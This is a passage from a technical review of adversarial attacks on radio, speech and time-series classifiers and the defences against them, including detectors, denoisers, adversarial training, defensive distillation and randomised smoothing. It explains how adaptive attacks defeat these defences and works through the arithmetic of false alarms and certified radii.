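δ = ε · sign(½ · ∇ₓL₁ + ½ · ∇ₓL₂).

In the linear example with 60% agreement, the two gradients cancel wherever they disagree, so the attacker leaves those samples unchanged. The attack then has 60% of its full effect on each network, instead of 100% on one and 20% on the other. The simulated attack followed this pattern and had high success on both networks. Because this method targets two known models, it does not show transfer to an unknown one.

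### Transformers and pretrained time-series models

The older transfer experiments used mostly convolutional and recurrent networks. Transformers, which relate every part of an input to every other part, are now used for many of the same tasks. In Ma and colleagues' radar tests, one surrogate was a vision transformer and all four targets were convolutional. PGD examples computed on that surrogate fooled two of the targets less than 7% of the time. The combined method raised those two rates to 57% and 66%, though the same doubt about collapsed labels applies.

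Baronov and colleagues included PatchTST, a transformer for time series, among the targets of their generator attack and found it no safer than the other networks. They describe their generators as transferable because a generator of one architecture can fool a classifier of another. But each generator was trained on the gradients of the classifier it attacked. The result therefore shows that the generator's architecture matters little, but doesn't establish whether its perturbations work on a classifier it wasn't trained against.

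Another of their methods is closer to a black-box attack. They run the ten-step FGSM on the training series once, store the perturbations, and train a generator to reproduce them without further access to the classifier. On the largest of their three datasets, the best generators nearly matched the original attack. An attacker could compute the stored perturbations on a surrogate instead, but the generator would then inherit the surrogate's errors.

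Foundation models for time series raise the same concern as Wav2Vec2. Developers pretrain one large network on many datasets, and users adapt it to their own sensors. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) examines the adversarial robustness of such models across several domains. If many users adapt the same public network, an attacker can use that network as a surrogate for all of them. Olivier and Raj's results suggest that this could work well, but fine-tuning changes speech recognizers and sensor models by different amounts, so the size of the risk has to be tested directly.

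### What separates success from failure

The clearest difference in transfer is between untargeted and targeted attacks. Olivier and Raj tested both between two speech recognizers that shared an audio encoder. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 dB, untargeted PGD gave the second recognizer an error rate of 121% against the true text. The targeted attack mostly failed to transfer despite the large overlap in weights, with an error rate of 86% against the attacker's sentence.

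Similarity in architecture does not reliably predict whether an attack will transfer. Recognizers with the same architecture resisted each other's targeted examples, while an image network served well as a surrogate for DeepCorr. Shared training data better explain many of the successful transfers, as the fragile-features account predicts. However, most experiments that found strong transfer trained both models on the same data, so they do not show how much less successful an attacker without that data would be. The LoRa fingerprint attack, which used other devices, is the best evidence that this loss can be small.

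Perturbations made on spectrograms also fooled Koerich and colleagues' waveform network, despite its different preprocessing. The researchers had kept the original phases, so converting the spectrograms back to audio lost almost none of the perturbation. An attacker who has to estimate the phases would do worse. The researchers did not pursue the attack through mel spectrograms because even unattacked recordings were noisy after conversion back to audio.

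The radio channel distorts both the signals the attacker collects to build the surrogate and the perturbation sent to the target. Kim and colleagues simulated both effects, but only with a two-class classifier. Gazit and colleagues transmitted their perturbation to real receivers, but they had computed it on surrogates that included every classifier design they attacked. Neither experiment tested an attack on an unfamiliar classifier over a real channel, which is the situation most outside attackers would face.

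## Detecting and removing perturbations, 2018 to 2026

Speech follows regular patterns over time, and each modulation scheme gives a radio signal a characteristic distribution of amplitudes. An attacker optimises a perturbation to change the classifier's output, not to preserve these patterns, so early defenders hoped that attacks would disrupt them. A defender could then reject altered signals, or clean every signal before classifying it. However, Katzir and Elovici (2018) report in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces* that detectors based on image statistics had all failed against the strongest attacks of the time.

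### Statistical tests on radio signals

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, take the side of a jammer that wants to recognize BPSK transmissions while the sender disguises them with FGSM. Their first test uses the peak-to-average power ratio of each signal,

max |xⱼ|² / mean |xⱼ|²,

which differs between modulation schemes. If the network labels a group of signals as BPSK but their ratios do not look like those of BPSK, something may be wrong. A channel that weakens every sample equally leaves the ratio unchanged, although echoes can alter it.

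The second test uses the entropy of the classifier's output probabilities,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ · ln pᵢ.

Entropy is low when the network assigns most of the probability to one class. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 1.08. The network's outputs for unaltered signals nearly always had low entropy, but its outputs for FGSM examples were widely scattered.

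Neither test judges a single signal. Each compares a batch with a reference batch and computes a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both batches came from the same source. A low value suggests an attack. With 50 simulated signals per batch, the p-values were:

| Scheme | Power ratio, attacked | Power ratio, unattacked | Entropy, attacked | Entropy, unattacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
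| BPSK | 0.00003 | 0.004 | below 0.00001 | 0.67 |
| QPSK | 0.0004 | 0.24 | below 0.00001 | 0.36 |
| 8PSK | 0.00007 | 0.36 | below 0.00001 | 0.16 |
| 16QAM | 0.24 | 0.51 | below 0.00001 | 0.02 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the power test missed the attack on 16QAM and raised a false alarm on BPSK, while the entropy test raised a false alarm on 16QAM. Using batches of 200 signals corrected all three errors. But every signal in an attacked batch was adversarial, and a sender who perturbs only a few transmissions would be harder to detect.

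Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller used only FGSM and did not try an adaptive attack. The entropy test looks especially easy to evade, because an attacker can keep optimising until the network is confident of the wrong label. The Carlini-Wagner attack includes a margin, κ, for this purpose.

### Consistency over time in speech

*Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a more elaborate detector that relies on the order of words. It transcribes a whole recording and, separately, its first half, then compares the half's transcript with the start of the full one. The two should nearly agree for ordinary speech. One recording gave "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and its first half gave "then good bye said the raps". After an attack, the whole recording gave "this is an adversarial example", but its first half gave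 "thes on adequate".

The detector had an AUC of about 0.93 on two speech datasets. It suits transcription better than classification. Yang and colleagues did not apply it to one-second spoken commands, which contain too little speech to compare.

Yang and colleagues tested adaptive attacks. Perturbing only the first half of a recording worked in 2% of cases, and joining two separately attacked halves failed. A third attack optimised the whole recording and its first half together. This lowered the detector's AUC to 0.61 when the detector also used the first half, but the AUC stayed at 0.89 when the detector cut the recording at a random point between 20% and 80% of its length. They concluded that the random version was robust.

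Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, doubted this because the attacks had no limit on the perturbation and still did not always succeed. An attacker who may add any amount of noise can replace the recording altogether, so a failure rate above zero points to a fault in the attack. They minimised

L(f(x′), t) + L(f(x′ₚ), tₚ),

where x′ₚ is the first part of the altered recording, t is the target phrase and tₚ is the start of that phrase. An attacker might instead push the first part towards the start of the network's current transcript, but that transcript keeps changing during the search, and the two terms would then conflict. To handle random cuts, they ran the attack for cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% at once.

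Every example produced the target phrase and passed the detector. The median peak of the perturbation was 46 units on a 16-bit scale, compared with 41 without the detector, so evading it required a perturbation about 1 dB larger. The new attack closely resembled the third one that Yang and colleagues had tried. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a mistake in the original code for that attack but could not confirm it because the code was not public.

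### Tests on a network's activations

Other detectors examine the values inside the classifier, called activations. An adversarial example resembles its original class at the input and the wrong class at the output, so somewhere between the two it has to cross over. Katzir and Elovici look for that crossing:

1. Record the activations of every layer for the training inputs.
2. For a new input, find the five most similar training inputs at each layer and note their majority label. This gives a sequence of labels, one per layer.
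3. Estimate from ordinary data how often the label changes between one layer and the next.
4. Raise an alarm if the new input's sequence is too improbable.

An ordinary picture's label may change in the network's early layers and then settle. If an altered picture of a cat is near other cats until late in the network and near dogs after that, the detector treats the late change as suspicious. The detector trains only on ordinary inputs, so it needs no examples of the attack. It reached an AUC of 0.95 on small colour photographs under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which targets the classifier without accounting for the detector.

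Katzir and Elovici tested their method only on images, but nothing in it is specific to images. They describe an earlier detector network that also took activations as its input, and an attack that fooled both the classifier and the detector by treating them as one system. Their own nearest-neighbour step has no gradient, which rules out the simplest version of that attack. An attacker could instead alter the input until its activations at an inner layer match those of a genuine input from another class, and the labels from that layer on would then look ordinary. Tramèr and colleagues found this approach effective against many detectors but did not try it on this one.

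### Filters and attacks through them

Simply rounding audio samples can remove a perturbation. Yang and colleagues rounded each sample to the nearest multiple of 256. Samples of 1,000 and 1,005 both become 1,024, for example, so most changes of 5 units disappear. When an attack on a spoken-command classifier changed each sample by at most 5 units, rounding cut the attack's success rate from 84% to 2.1%. Accuracy on unaltered commands fell only from 89.2% to 89.0%.

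An attacker who knows about the rounding can change samples by multiples of 256, which survive it. Yang and colleagues built this into Carlini and Wagner's attack on speech transcription, and made similar changes to defeat two other filters:

| Filter | Success of adaptive attack, two collections | Peak of perturbation relative to speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | −36 dB, −36 dB |
| Halving the sampling rate | 92%, 90% | −21 dB, −21 dB |
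| Median of neighbouring samples | 98%, 96% | −24 dB, −23 dB |
| Rounding to multiples of 256 | 98%, 100% | −11 dB, −9 dB |

The filters failed to stop the attack but made it much louder. For rounding, the increase was about 25 dB, an 18-fold rise in amplitude that many listeners would notice, although the paper describes the increase in volume as small.

The general method for attacking through a filter comes from image research. Let g be the cleaning step, so that the classifier receives g(x). If g is differentiable, the attacker applies the chain rule and needs nothing new. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, observed that a cleaning step should change its input only slightly, so g(x) ≈ x and its derivative is roughly 1. The attacker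 therefore runs the real cleaning step when computing the classifier's answer and ignores it when computing the gradient:

∇ₓL(θ, g(x), y) ≈ ∇_zL(θ, z, y), evaluated at z = g(x).

The approximation is slightly wrong at each step, but over many steps it usually produces an adversarial example. If the defence changes the input at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as Qin and colleagues did with simulated rooms.

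Athalye and colleagues examined nine image defences from a 2018 conference. Seven depended on hiding or distorting the gradient, and the team's new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) similarly reports that an earlier image-cleaning defence kept only 3.6% and 11.3% accuracy on two networks when the attacker approximated the defence's gradient.

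By 2020 most designers of image defences were testing their work with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they chose. For some, they only had to choose the attack's settings more carefully. One group of networks had a reported accuracy of 48% under attack. Tripling the attack's step size reduced this to 26%, and using 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a different search method reduced it to zero.

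Published results can show signs that a model's gradients are hidden. One is an attack that gets weaker with more steps, and another is an attack with full knowledge of the model that does no better than one without it. In tests by Baronov and colleagues, ten-step FGSM fooled a recurrent network less often than single-step FGSM did, so the network's apparent resistance to the longer attack is probably weak evidence of robustness.

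### Wavelets and a support vector machine

Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2019), in *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, cleaned the input and also replaced the neural classifier. They converted each recording to wavelet spectrograms, sharpened them, compressed them to half size and smoothed them with an autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. They then described small patches by the direction and strength of their edges, grouped similar patches into clusters, and classified the result with a support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes by the widest possible margin.

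The SVM system was less accurate than the best neural networks on three collections of everyday sounds, scoring 79%, 60% and 86% compared with 83%, 71% and 91%. Attacks computed on the neural networks fooled those networks more than 90% of the time and the SVM system 42% to 60% of the time. The lower figures measure how well the attacks transfer, so they do not show what an attacker could do with gradients from the SVM system itself.

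Esmaeilpour and colleagues also used two attacks designed for SVMs. One is a poisoning attack that flips labels in the training data. The other is an evasion attack that fooled their system 58% to 62% of the time and a plain SVM more than 90% of the time. The evasion attack was only partly adaptive, because their formula for it covers the SVM but not the edge and clustering steps that precede the SVM. An attack that approximated those steps would be a harder test.

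The fooling rates also seem to count every misclassified recording. On the collection where the system's accuracy was 60%, it already misclassified 40% of unaltered recordings, so a fooling rate of 50% there may mean the transferred attack caused few new errors.

### Autoencoders and generative denoisers

A defender can also train a network to remove perturbations. Yang and colleagues tried an autoencoder on speech, but it removed much of the speech along with the perturbation. The word error rate on unaltered recordings rose from 27.5% to 57.6% in one collection and from 12.4% to 30.0% in the other. Attacked recordings still had error rates of 76.5% and 99.4%, so the researchers saw no reason to test an adaptive attack.

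In radio, autoencoders have also served as detectors, because they tend to reconstruct unfamiliar inputs badly. *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (2024) criticises the tests of an earlier defence that paired such a detector with an adversarially trained classifier, because the designers had computed their attacks on the classifier alone. In one of the few adaptive tests of a radio defence, the 2024 study recomputed the PGD steps to account for both the detector and the classifier.

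A newer cleaning method borrows from image generators, which learn to turn noise into realistic pictures. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, trained a transformer to do this for I/Q samples. In training, they mix each clean signal x with random noise ε:

xₜ = t · x + (1 − t) · ε.

At t = 1 the mixture is the clean signal, and at t = 0 it is pure noise. The network takes xₜ and t and predicts the clean signal, x̂. The loss simplifies to

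‖x̂ − x‖² / (1 − t)²,

so errors count for more when there was little noise to remove. No adversarial examples are involved, and training took 1.21 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 14.68 for adversarial training.

To clean a received signal, the defender passes it through the network once, with a start time t that tells the network how much noise to expect. A lower value removes more of the perturbation and more of the signal. Liu and colleagues tested 24 modulation schemes at an SNR of 10 dB:

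| Start time | No attack | PGD, limit 0.1 | PGD, limit 0.2 | PGD-like attack with momentum, limit 0.2 | Carlini-Wagner, 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | 37.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% | 28.8% | 36.3% |
| 0.800 | 53.5% | 45.0% | 38.6% | 25.8% | 46.7% |
| 0.850 | 70.0% | 42.3% | 37.1% | 22.8% | 61.3% |
| 0.900 | 80.4% | 37.9% | 34.1% | 19.2% | 70.7% |

The denoiser used a fixed setting of 0.850, since a defender will not know the attack in advance. At that setting, its accuracy on clean signals was 70%, about 6 percentage points above that of the adversarially trained network used for comparison. In relative terms, the denoiser's accuracy was at least a fifth higher than that network's under PGD, but as little as 4% higher under the momentum attack.

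Liu and colleagues do not report any attack computed through the denoiser, and their attacks appear to have targeted the classifier alone. At a start time of 0.700, accuracy was higher under the weaker PGD attack than without any attack. An attacker optimising against the whole system could have avoided raising accuracy by leaving the signal unchanged, though differences between test samples might explain so small a gap. An adaptive attack would be easy to run because the denoiser is a single pass through a differentiable network. Until someone tries one, the reported accuracies measure robustness only against attackers who don't know about the denoiser.

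### A receiver that knows the sender's perturbation

Perturbations are easier to remove when the sender and receiver cooperate. In *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (Yuan and Sahay, 2025), a sender perturbs its own signal to stop an eavesdropper from identifying the device. The intended receiver must also identify the device, but it knows how the sender computes the perturbation, so it can train an autoencoder on pairs of perturbed and clean signals, at an SPR of 20 dB, to recover the clean signal.

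The experiment used recorded Wi-Fi signals from 30 devices, five of them trusted, and added the perturbations in software. Without a perturbation, the receiver distinguished trusted from untrusted devices with 88% accuracy. An unprepared eavesdropper's accuracy fell as low as 30% under FGSM and 20% under PGD. But the classification is binary, so an eavesdropper with 20% accuracy could reach 80% by reversing every answer.

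Yuan and Sahay also countered the perturbation by giving the eavesdropper a network that takes spectrograms, since the sender computes the perturbation on a network that takes I/Q samples. Under PGD, the spectrogram network's accuracy settled near 80% when its layers differed from those of the receiver's network, and fell to 60% when they were similar. Yuan and Sahay explain this by showing that the perturbations mostly changed high or low frequencies, while the spectrogram network relied on those in between.

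Yuan and Sahay prove that the perturbation barely affects the spectrogram, but their proof assumes this separation of frequencies. A sender who expected a spectrogram network could compute gradients through the transform, as Gazit and colleagues did for drone detectors, and place the perturbation in the middle frequencies. Yuan and Sahay did not test such a sender. They also left out an eavesdropper who knows everything about the receiver and could copy its autoencoder, so the scheme depends on keeping the cleaning method secret.

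### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a detector that nobody evades can be of little use if attacks are rare. Suppose that a monitor checks 100,000 windows of a signal, of which one in 1,000 contains an attack. The detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary windows:

- Of the 100 attacked windows, it flags 95.
- Of the 99,900 ordinary windows, it flags 4,995.

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 2%. In general, with a for the share of windows under attack, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

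d · a / (d · a + f · (1 − a)).

Even if the detector caught every attack, only about 2% of its alarms would be real attacks. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise that share to 49%. A monitor that checks one window per second would then raise about 86 false alarms a day instead of 4,300.

An AUC does not show how a detector performs at such low false-alarm rates. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* (2021) is more informative because it measures detection at fixed false-alarm rates of 5% and 0.1%. Its detector rebuilds a recording with a speech-generating network and checks how much the speaker-recognition score changes. At 0.1% false alarms, it caught more attacks than a simple smoothing filter did at 5%. Versions that used Griffin-Lim reconstruction instead lost much of their detection rate under the stricter false-alarm limits. The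 radio comparison in *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense* allowed 10% false alarms. At that rate, only 1% of alarms in this example would be real, even if the detector caught every attack.

Requiring two alarms in a row would cut false alarms from 5% to 0.25% if the errors were independent. But neighbouring windows often share most of their samples, so a detector that is wrong about one is likely to be wrong about the next.

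Cleaning raises no alarms, but it alters every window, so it too can cause errors on clean signals. Moving the start time of Liu and colleagues' denoiser from 0.900 to 0.850 raises accuracy under the weaker PGD attack by 4.4 percentage points and lowers accuracy on clean signals by 10.4. Over the same 100,000 windows, the classifier would get about four more attacked windows right and about 10,400 more ordinary ones wrong. The stronger cleaning is worthwhile only if an error on an attacked window does more than 2,000 times as much harm as an error on an ordinary one.

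## Training and certifying classifiers against perturbations, 2020 to 2026

A defender can change the classifier so that small perturbations no longer alter its output, instead of detecting or removing the perturbations. Adversarial training does this by training the classifier on perturbed examples, but it offers no guarantee. Randomised smoothing provides a mathematically proven guarantee, but only against weak perturbations.

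### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, makes the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. One training step on a batch of 100 labelled signals goes as follows:

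1. Hold θ fixed and run a few steps of PGD on each signal, which gives 100 perturbations.
2. Add each perturbation to its signal and keep the correct label.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ.
4. Move θ a small step against that gradient.

The network has now changed, so the old perturbations may no longer fool it, and the defender computes new ones for the next batch. Many defenders also keep unaltered signals in the loss:

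λ · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − λ) · L(θ, x + δ, y).

*Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* balances the two losses this way for modulation classifiers and generates its perturbations with several attack methods and substitute networks.

Searching for perturbations with ten steps of PGD adds ten gradient computations per signal, so a training step should take about eleven times as much computation as usual. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robust ViT-based Automatic Modulation Recognition in Practical Deep Learning-based Wireless Systems*, report a smaller increase, by a factor of about 5.4, for two networks. FGSM is a popular shortcut because it needs only one extra gradient computation per signal.

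### Why clean accuracy falls

Suppose a machine reports 1,001 readings, each with random noise of standard deviation 0.05. In a healthy machine, 1,000 weak readings average 0.005 each and one strong reading averages 0.05. In a worn machine, the averages have the opposite sign. A classifier that adds up the weak readings is right 99.9% of the time, because the noise mostly cancels. An attacker who can change every reading by 0.01 reverses the sign of all the weak averages and cuts this classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong reading is right 84% of the time without an attack and 79% of the time under one. Adversarial training therefore leads to a classifier that relies on the strong reading, which lowers accuracy without an attack by 16 percentage points.

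How much clean accuracy is lost depends on the data. With nine strong readings instead of one, a classifier that uses only those would be right more than 99% of the time with or without the attack. This may help explain why researchers disagree about the trade-off. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists it among the most important flaws of adversarial training, but also cites theorists who doubt that it is unavoidable. Fink and colleagues' network for aligning crystals at CERN, for instance, lost no clean accuracy when they fine-tuned it.

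*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains each network on perturbations of several sizes. On small colour photographs, a large network's accuracy was 94% without an attack, 89% when each pixel could change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range, and 48% at 8/255. Training on a larger share of clean examples raised the network's accuracy without an attack by 0.4 percentage points but lowered its accuracy at 8/255 by 1.6 points. The same change raised both accuracies on a smaller network.

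### Clean and robust accuracy on signals

In *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020) retrained networks that classify everyday sounds from spectrograms. In *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024) retrained VT-CNN2, the modulation classifier that Sadeghi and Larsson had attacked. In *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) worked on transformers for the same task that were small enough for devices with little power and memory. Li and colleagues designed a larger transformer for this task.

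A dash in the table means that the main text of the paper gives no figure.

| Study and test | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonso Sallo and colleagues, most accurate network, city sounds | 91% | 65% | – | – |
| Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, FGSM at the largest limit | about 80% | 76% | 10% | about 60% |
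| Li and colleagues, PGD, indoors | 82% | – | 7% | 71% |
| Li and colleagues, PGD, outdoors | 93% | – | 5% | 68% |
| Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, small transformer, PGD at an SPR of 20 dB | – | 79% (under a 40 dB attack) | about 37% | 51% |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other, because the data, attacks and perturbation sizes all differ. Li and colleagues recorded more than 30 million samples of their own, partly because they had found faults in RML2016.10a, the public dataset used in much of the radio research. Many of its signals in two analogue modulation schemes contain only noise or a flat line, even at a labelled SNR of 18 dB. No classifier can reliably tell such signals apart, so accuracy on this dataset is low even without an attack.

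Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy most in sound classifiers. Alfonso Sallo and colleagues tested six networks with four kinds of input on two datasets, and clean accuracy fell in all 48 cases, by 7 to 29 percentage points and by 18 on average. They used only FGSM to generate the adversarial training examples because stronger attacks took too much time and memory.

They then ran six attacks on the retrained networks and measured the attacks' success by AUC rather than accuracy. Success had exceeded 0.9 on the original networks. On the retrained ones, it was between 0.49 and 0.59 when the perturbation's L2 norm was limited to 3. Without that limit it exceeded 0.9 again, but the attacker needed perturbations about twice as large on average. Retraining therefore forced the attacker to use a perturbation 6 dB stronger, but it lowered clean accuracy by 18 points. The 6 dB figure applies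 only to an attacker who can edit the spectrogram directly.

### Perturbations that were not in the training set

A defender has to choose the size of the training perturbations without knowing the size the attacker will use. Krunz, Zhang and Ditzler (2022), in *Application of adversarial machine learning in protocol and modulation misclassification*, trained VT-CNN2 on equal numbers of clean signals and FGSM examples with a perturbation limit of 0.005. This also improved accuracy under attacks with limits of 0.001 and 0.0025, because FGSM perturbations of different sizes point in the same direction. Under attacks with limits below about 0.0005, however, the retrained network did worse than the original.

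Two years later, the same three researchers tried estimating the attack's size before classifying each signal. A recurrent network assigned the signal one of four perturbation limits (0, 0.001, 0.003 or 0.005) and passed it to a classifier trained for that limit. The network chose the correct limit for 72% of signals and was at most one step off for 97%. It also labeled 31% of clean signals as attacked, which may account for part of the loss in clean accuracy.

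The type of attack used in training also mattered. Against DeepFool attacks, training on FGSM examples improved accuracy by only 8 points, while training on DeepFool examples raised it to 57%. Defenders can train on more types of attack, but each one requires more computation, and attackers can still invent new ones.

The 60% figure in the table is also likely optimistic. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler describe an attacker with perfect knowledge of the defender, but this attacker steals the network before the defender retrains it. Krunz and colleagues state that the attacker has no access to the retrained network. The tests therefore measure how well attacks transfer from the old network to the new one. An adaptive attacker would compute gradients through the size estimator and the retrained classifiers together, and might succeed just by making the estimator choose the wrong classifier.

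Li and colleagues set the size by measuring the background noise. They scale each training perturbation p′ to the energy of recorded noise n,

p = p′ · ‖n‖₂ / ‖p′‖₂,

and use the largest value in p as the L-infinity limit ε. They argue that a receiver would notice anything much stronger and that anything much weaker would have little effect.

They also tested the retrained network over the air, with perturbations computed on that network and sent by a separate transmitter. Accuracy was 49% and 51% at two indoor locations and 21% outdoors, compared with 68% to 71% in software. The perturbation may not be the main cause of the drop, because in an earlier test without any attack, their network averaged only 55% to 58% on recordings from locations it had not trained on. The over-the-air signals were also new recordings, so a control test without the perturbation would have shown how much of the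 loss came from the attack.

### Passing robustness to a small network

Adversarial training worked less well on small networks. In tests by Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, a transformer with 801,675 parameters kept 63% accuracy under PGD at an SPR of about 20 dB, while one with 230,699 parameters kept 51%.

They narrowed the gap by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Earlier methods had the student copy the teacher's output probabilities. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues had it copy the attention maps, which are arrays showing how heavily the transformer weighs each part of a signal when it processes every other part. Both networks receive the same adversarial example, and the student minimises

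L(θ, x + δ, y) + (differences between the teacher's and the student's attention maps).

The small transformer's accuracy under PGD rose from 51% to about 63%, the same as the teacher's. Three methods that copied output probabilities reached about 53%.

Their explanation is that the student's loss changes more slowly around each signal. The average L2 norm of its input gradient was 0.015, compared with 0.039 after adversarial training and 0.066 after ordinary training. Under a linear approximation, the same small perturbation should therefore raise the student's loss less than a quarter as much as the ordinarily trained network's. But a small gradient can also be an artefact, as it was in an earlier use of distillation.

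### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which researchers later tried in mobile networks, uses a softmax with an adjustable temperature T:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the logit for class i. A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly. With logits of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at T = 1, but almost equal at T = 100. The defender proceeds in three steps:

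1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Label the training inputs with that network's output probabilities. These soft labels also record which wrong classes are the most plausible.
3. Train a second network on the soft labels at the same temperature, then use it at T = 1.

The change of temperature reduced the second network's gradient to zero, a simpler effect than the smoother function that soft labels were meant to teach it. To produce probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at T = 100, the network needs logits of 300, 100 and 0. At T = 1, these logits give the second class a probability of about e^(−200), or 10^(−87), which the computer rounds to zero because it is too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks normally use. The correct class then has a probability of exactly 1, so the loss and its gradient are both 0. FGSM leaves the input unchanged because it perturbs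 the input using the sign of this gradient.

The decision boundary, however, is unchanged. Dividing all the logits by 100 restores a useful gradient without changing any label. Carlini and Wagner's image attack avoided the problem because its penalty compares the logits directly, before the softmax flattens their differences.

The small radio transformer passes one check for gradient masking, because direct PGD attacks lowered its accuracy more than transferred ones. It kept 63% accuracy against examples computed on the transformer itself and 80% against those computed on a surrogate. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues used only PGD and a single-step gradient attack, so an attack on the logits would be a useful further test.

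### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing changes how a classifier reaches its answer so that its robustness can be proved. The defender adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each of many copies of the input, classifies them all and returns the most common label. *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) describes a version for time series that averages the classifier's outputs instead of counting labels.

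Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, A, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up, B. No perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which flat boundaries separate the classes and the attacker pushes the input straight towards B. A push of length d shifts the noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. The probability of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), and that of B rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). The two are equal when d = R. For any other classifier with the same pA and pB, changing the prediction takes a push of at least R.

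The defender has to estimate pA. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2019. The defender uses a first batch of noisy copies to select the label and a second batch to compute a lower bound on pA at a chosen confidence level. If the bound is above one half, the defender uses it as pA and sets pB to 1 − pA, which simplifies the radius to σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). Otherwise the classifier abstains.

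#### A worked example

Take a signal of 256 samples with an average power of 1, and let σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, the radius is

R = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32.

The signal's L2 norm is √256 = 16, so a perturbation with the maximum certified norm of 0.32 has an SPR of 20 · log₁₀(16/0.32) = 34 dB. The certificate covers every perturbation at least 34 dB below the signal. The defender's added noise has a power of 0.25² = 0.0625, only 12 dB below the signal. This is about 150 times the power of the largest perturbation the certificate covers.

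This noise also lowers clean accuracy. A perturbation at 16 dB can already cause bit errors in 64QAM, so noise at 12 dB would blur its constellation points together and make it hard to distinguish from 16QAM.

The certified radius shrinks relative to the signal as the signal gets longer, because the signal's norm grows with the square root of the number of samples and the radius does not depend on that number. With the same σ and probabilities, the certificate covers perturbations at least 40 dB below the signal for 1,024 samples, and at least 52 dB below it for one second of speech (16,000 samples).

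Using more noisy copies helps only up to a point. Even if all of 100,000 copies agree, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that pA is at least 0.99993. In the example, this gives a radius of 0.95, which covers perturbations at least 24.5 dB below the signal. Li and colleagues' transformer classified about 3,400 signals a second, so it would take about half a minute to classify 100,000 copies of one signal.

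### Smoothing a modulation classifier

Kim and colleagues tested smoothing in their longer 2020 paper on radio attacks. They preferred it to adversarial training because it does not require knowing in advance what kind of attack to train on.

Kim and colleagues first added ten noisy copies of each signal to VT-CNN2's training data. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 or 0.005 improved accuracy at every attack strength tested. Stronger noise, at 0.01, helped against strong perturbations but made the network more vulnerable to weak ones. Adding more copies per signal made the network more robust but lengthened training. They point out that the original training set had fewer signals than the network had parameters, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra data.

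They then smoothed the classifier's answers by classifying 20 noisy copies of each received signal, with σ = 0.001. The smoothed classifier answers only if a statistical test finds a clear majority at 95% confidence. In one example, an attacker had disguised a 64QAM signal as 16QAM. Fourteen copies were classified as 64QAM and six as 16QAM. If both labels were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 11.5% of the time, which is above the 5% threshold, so the classifier abstained. In another example, the attacker had disguised 64QAM as 8PSK, but all 20 copies were classified correctly as 64QAM, so the classifier gave that answer.

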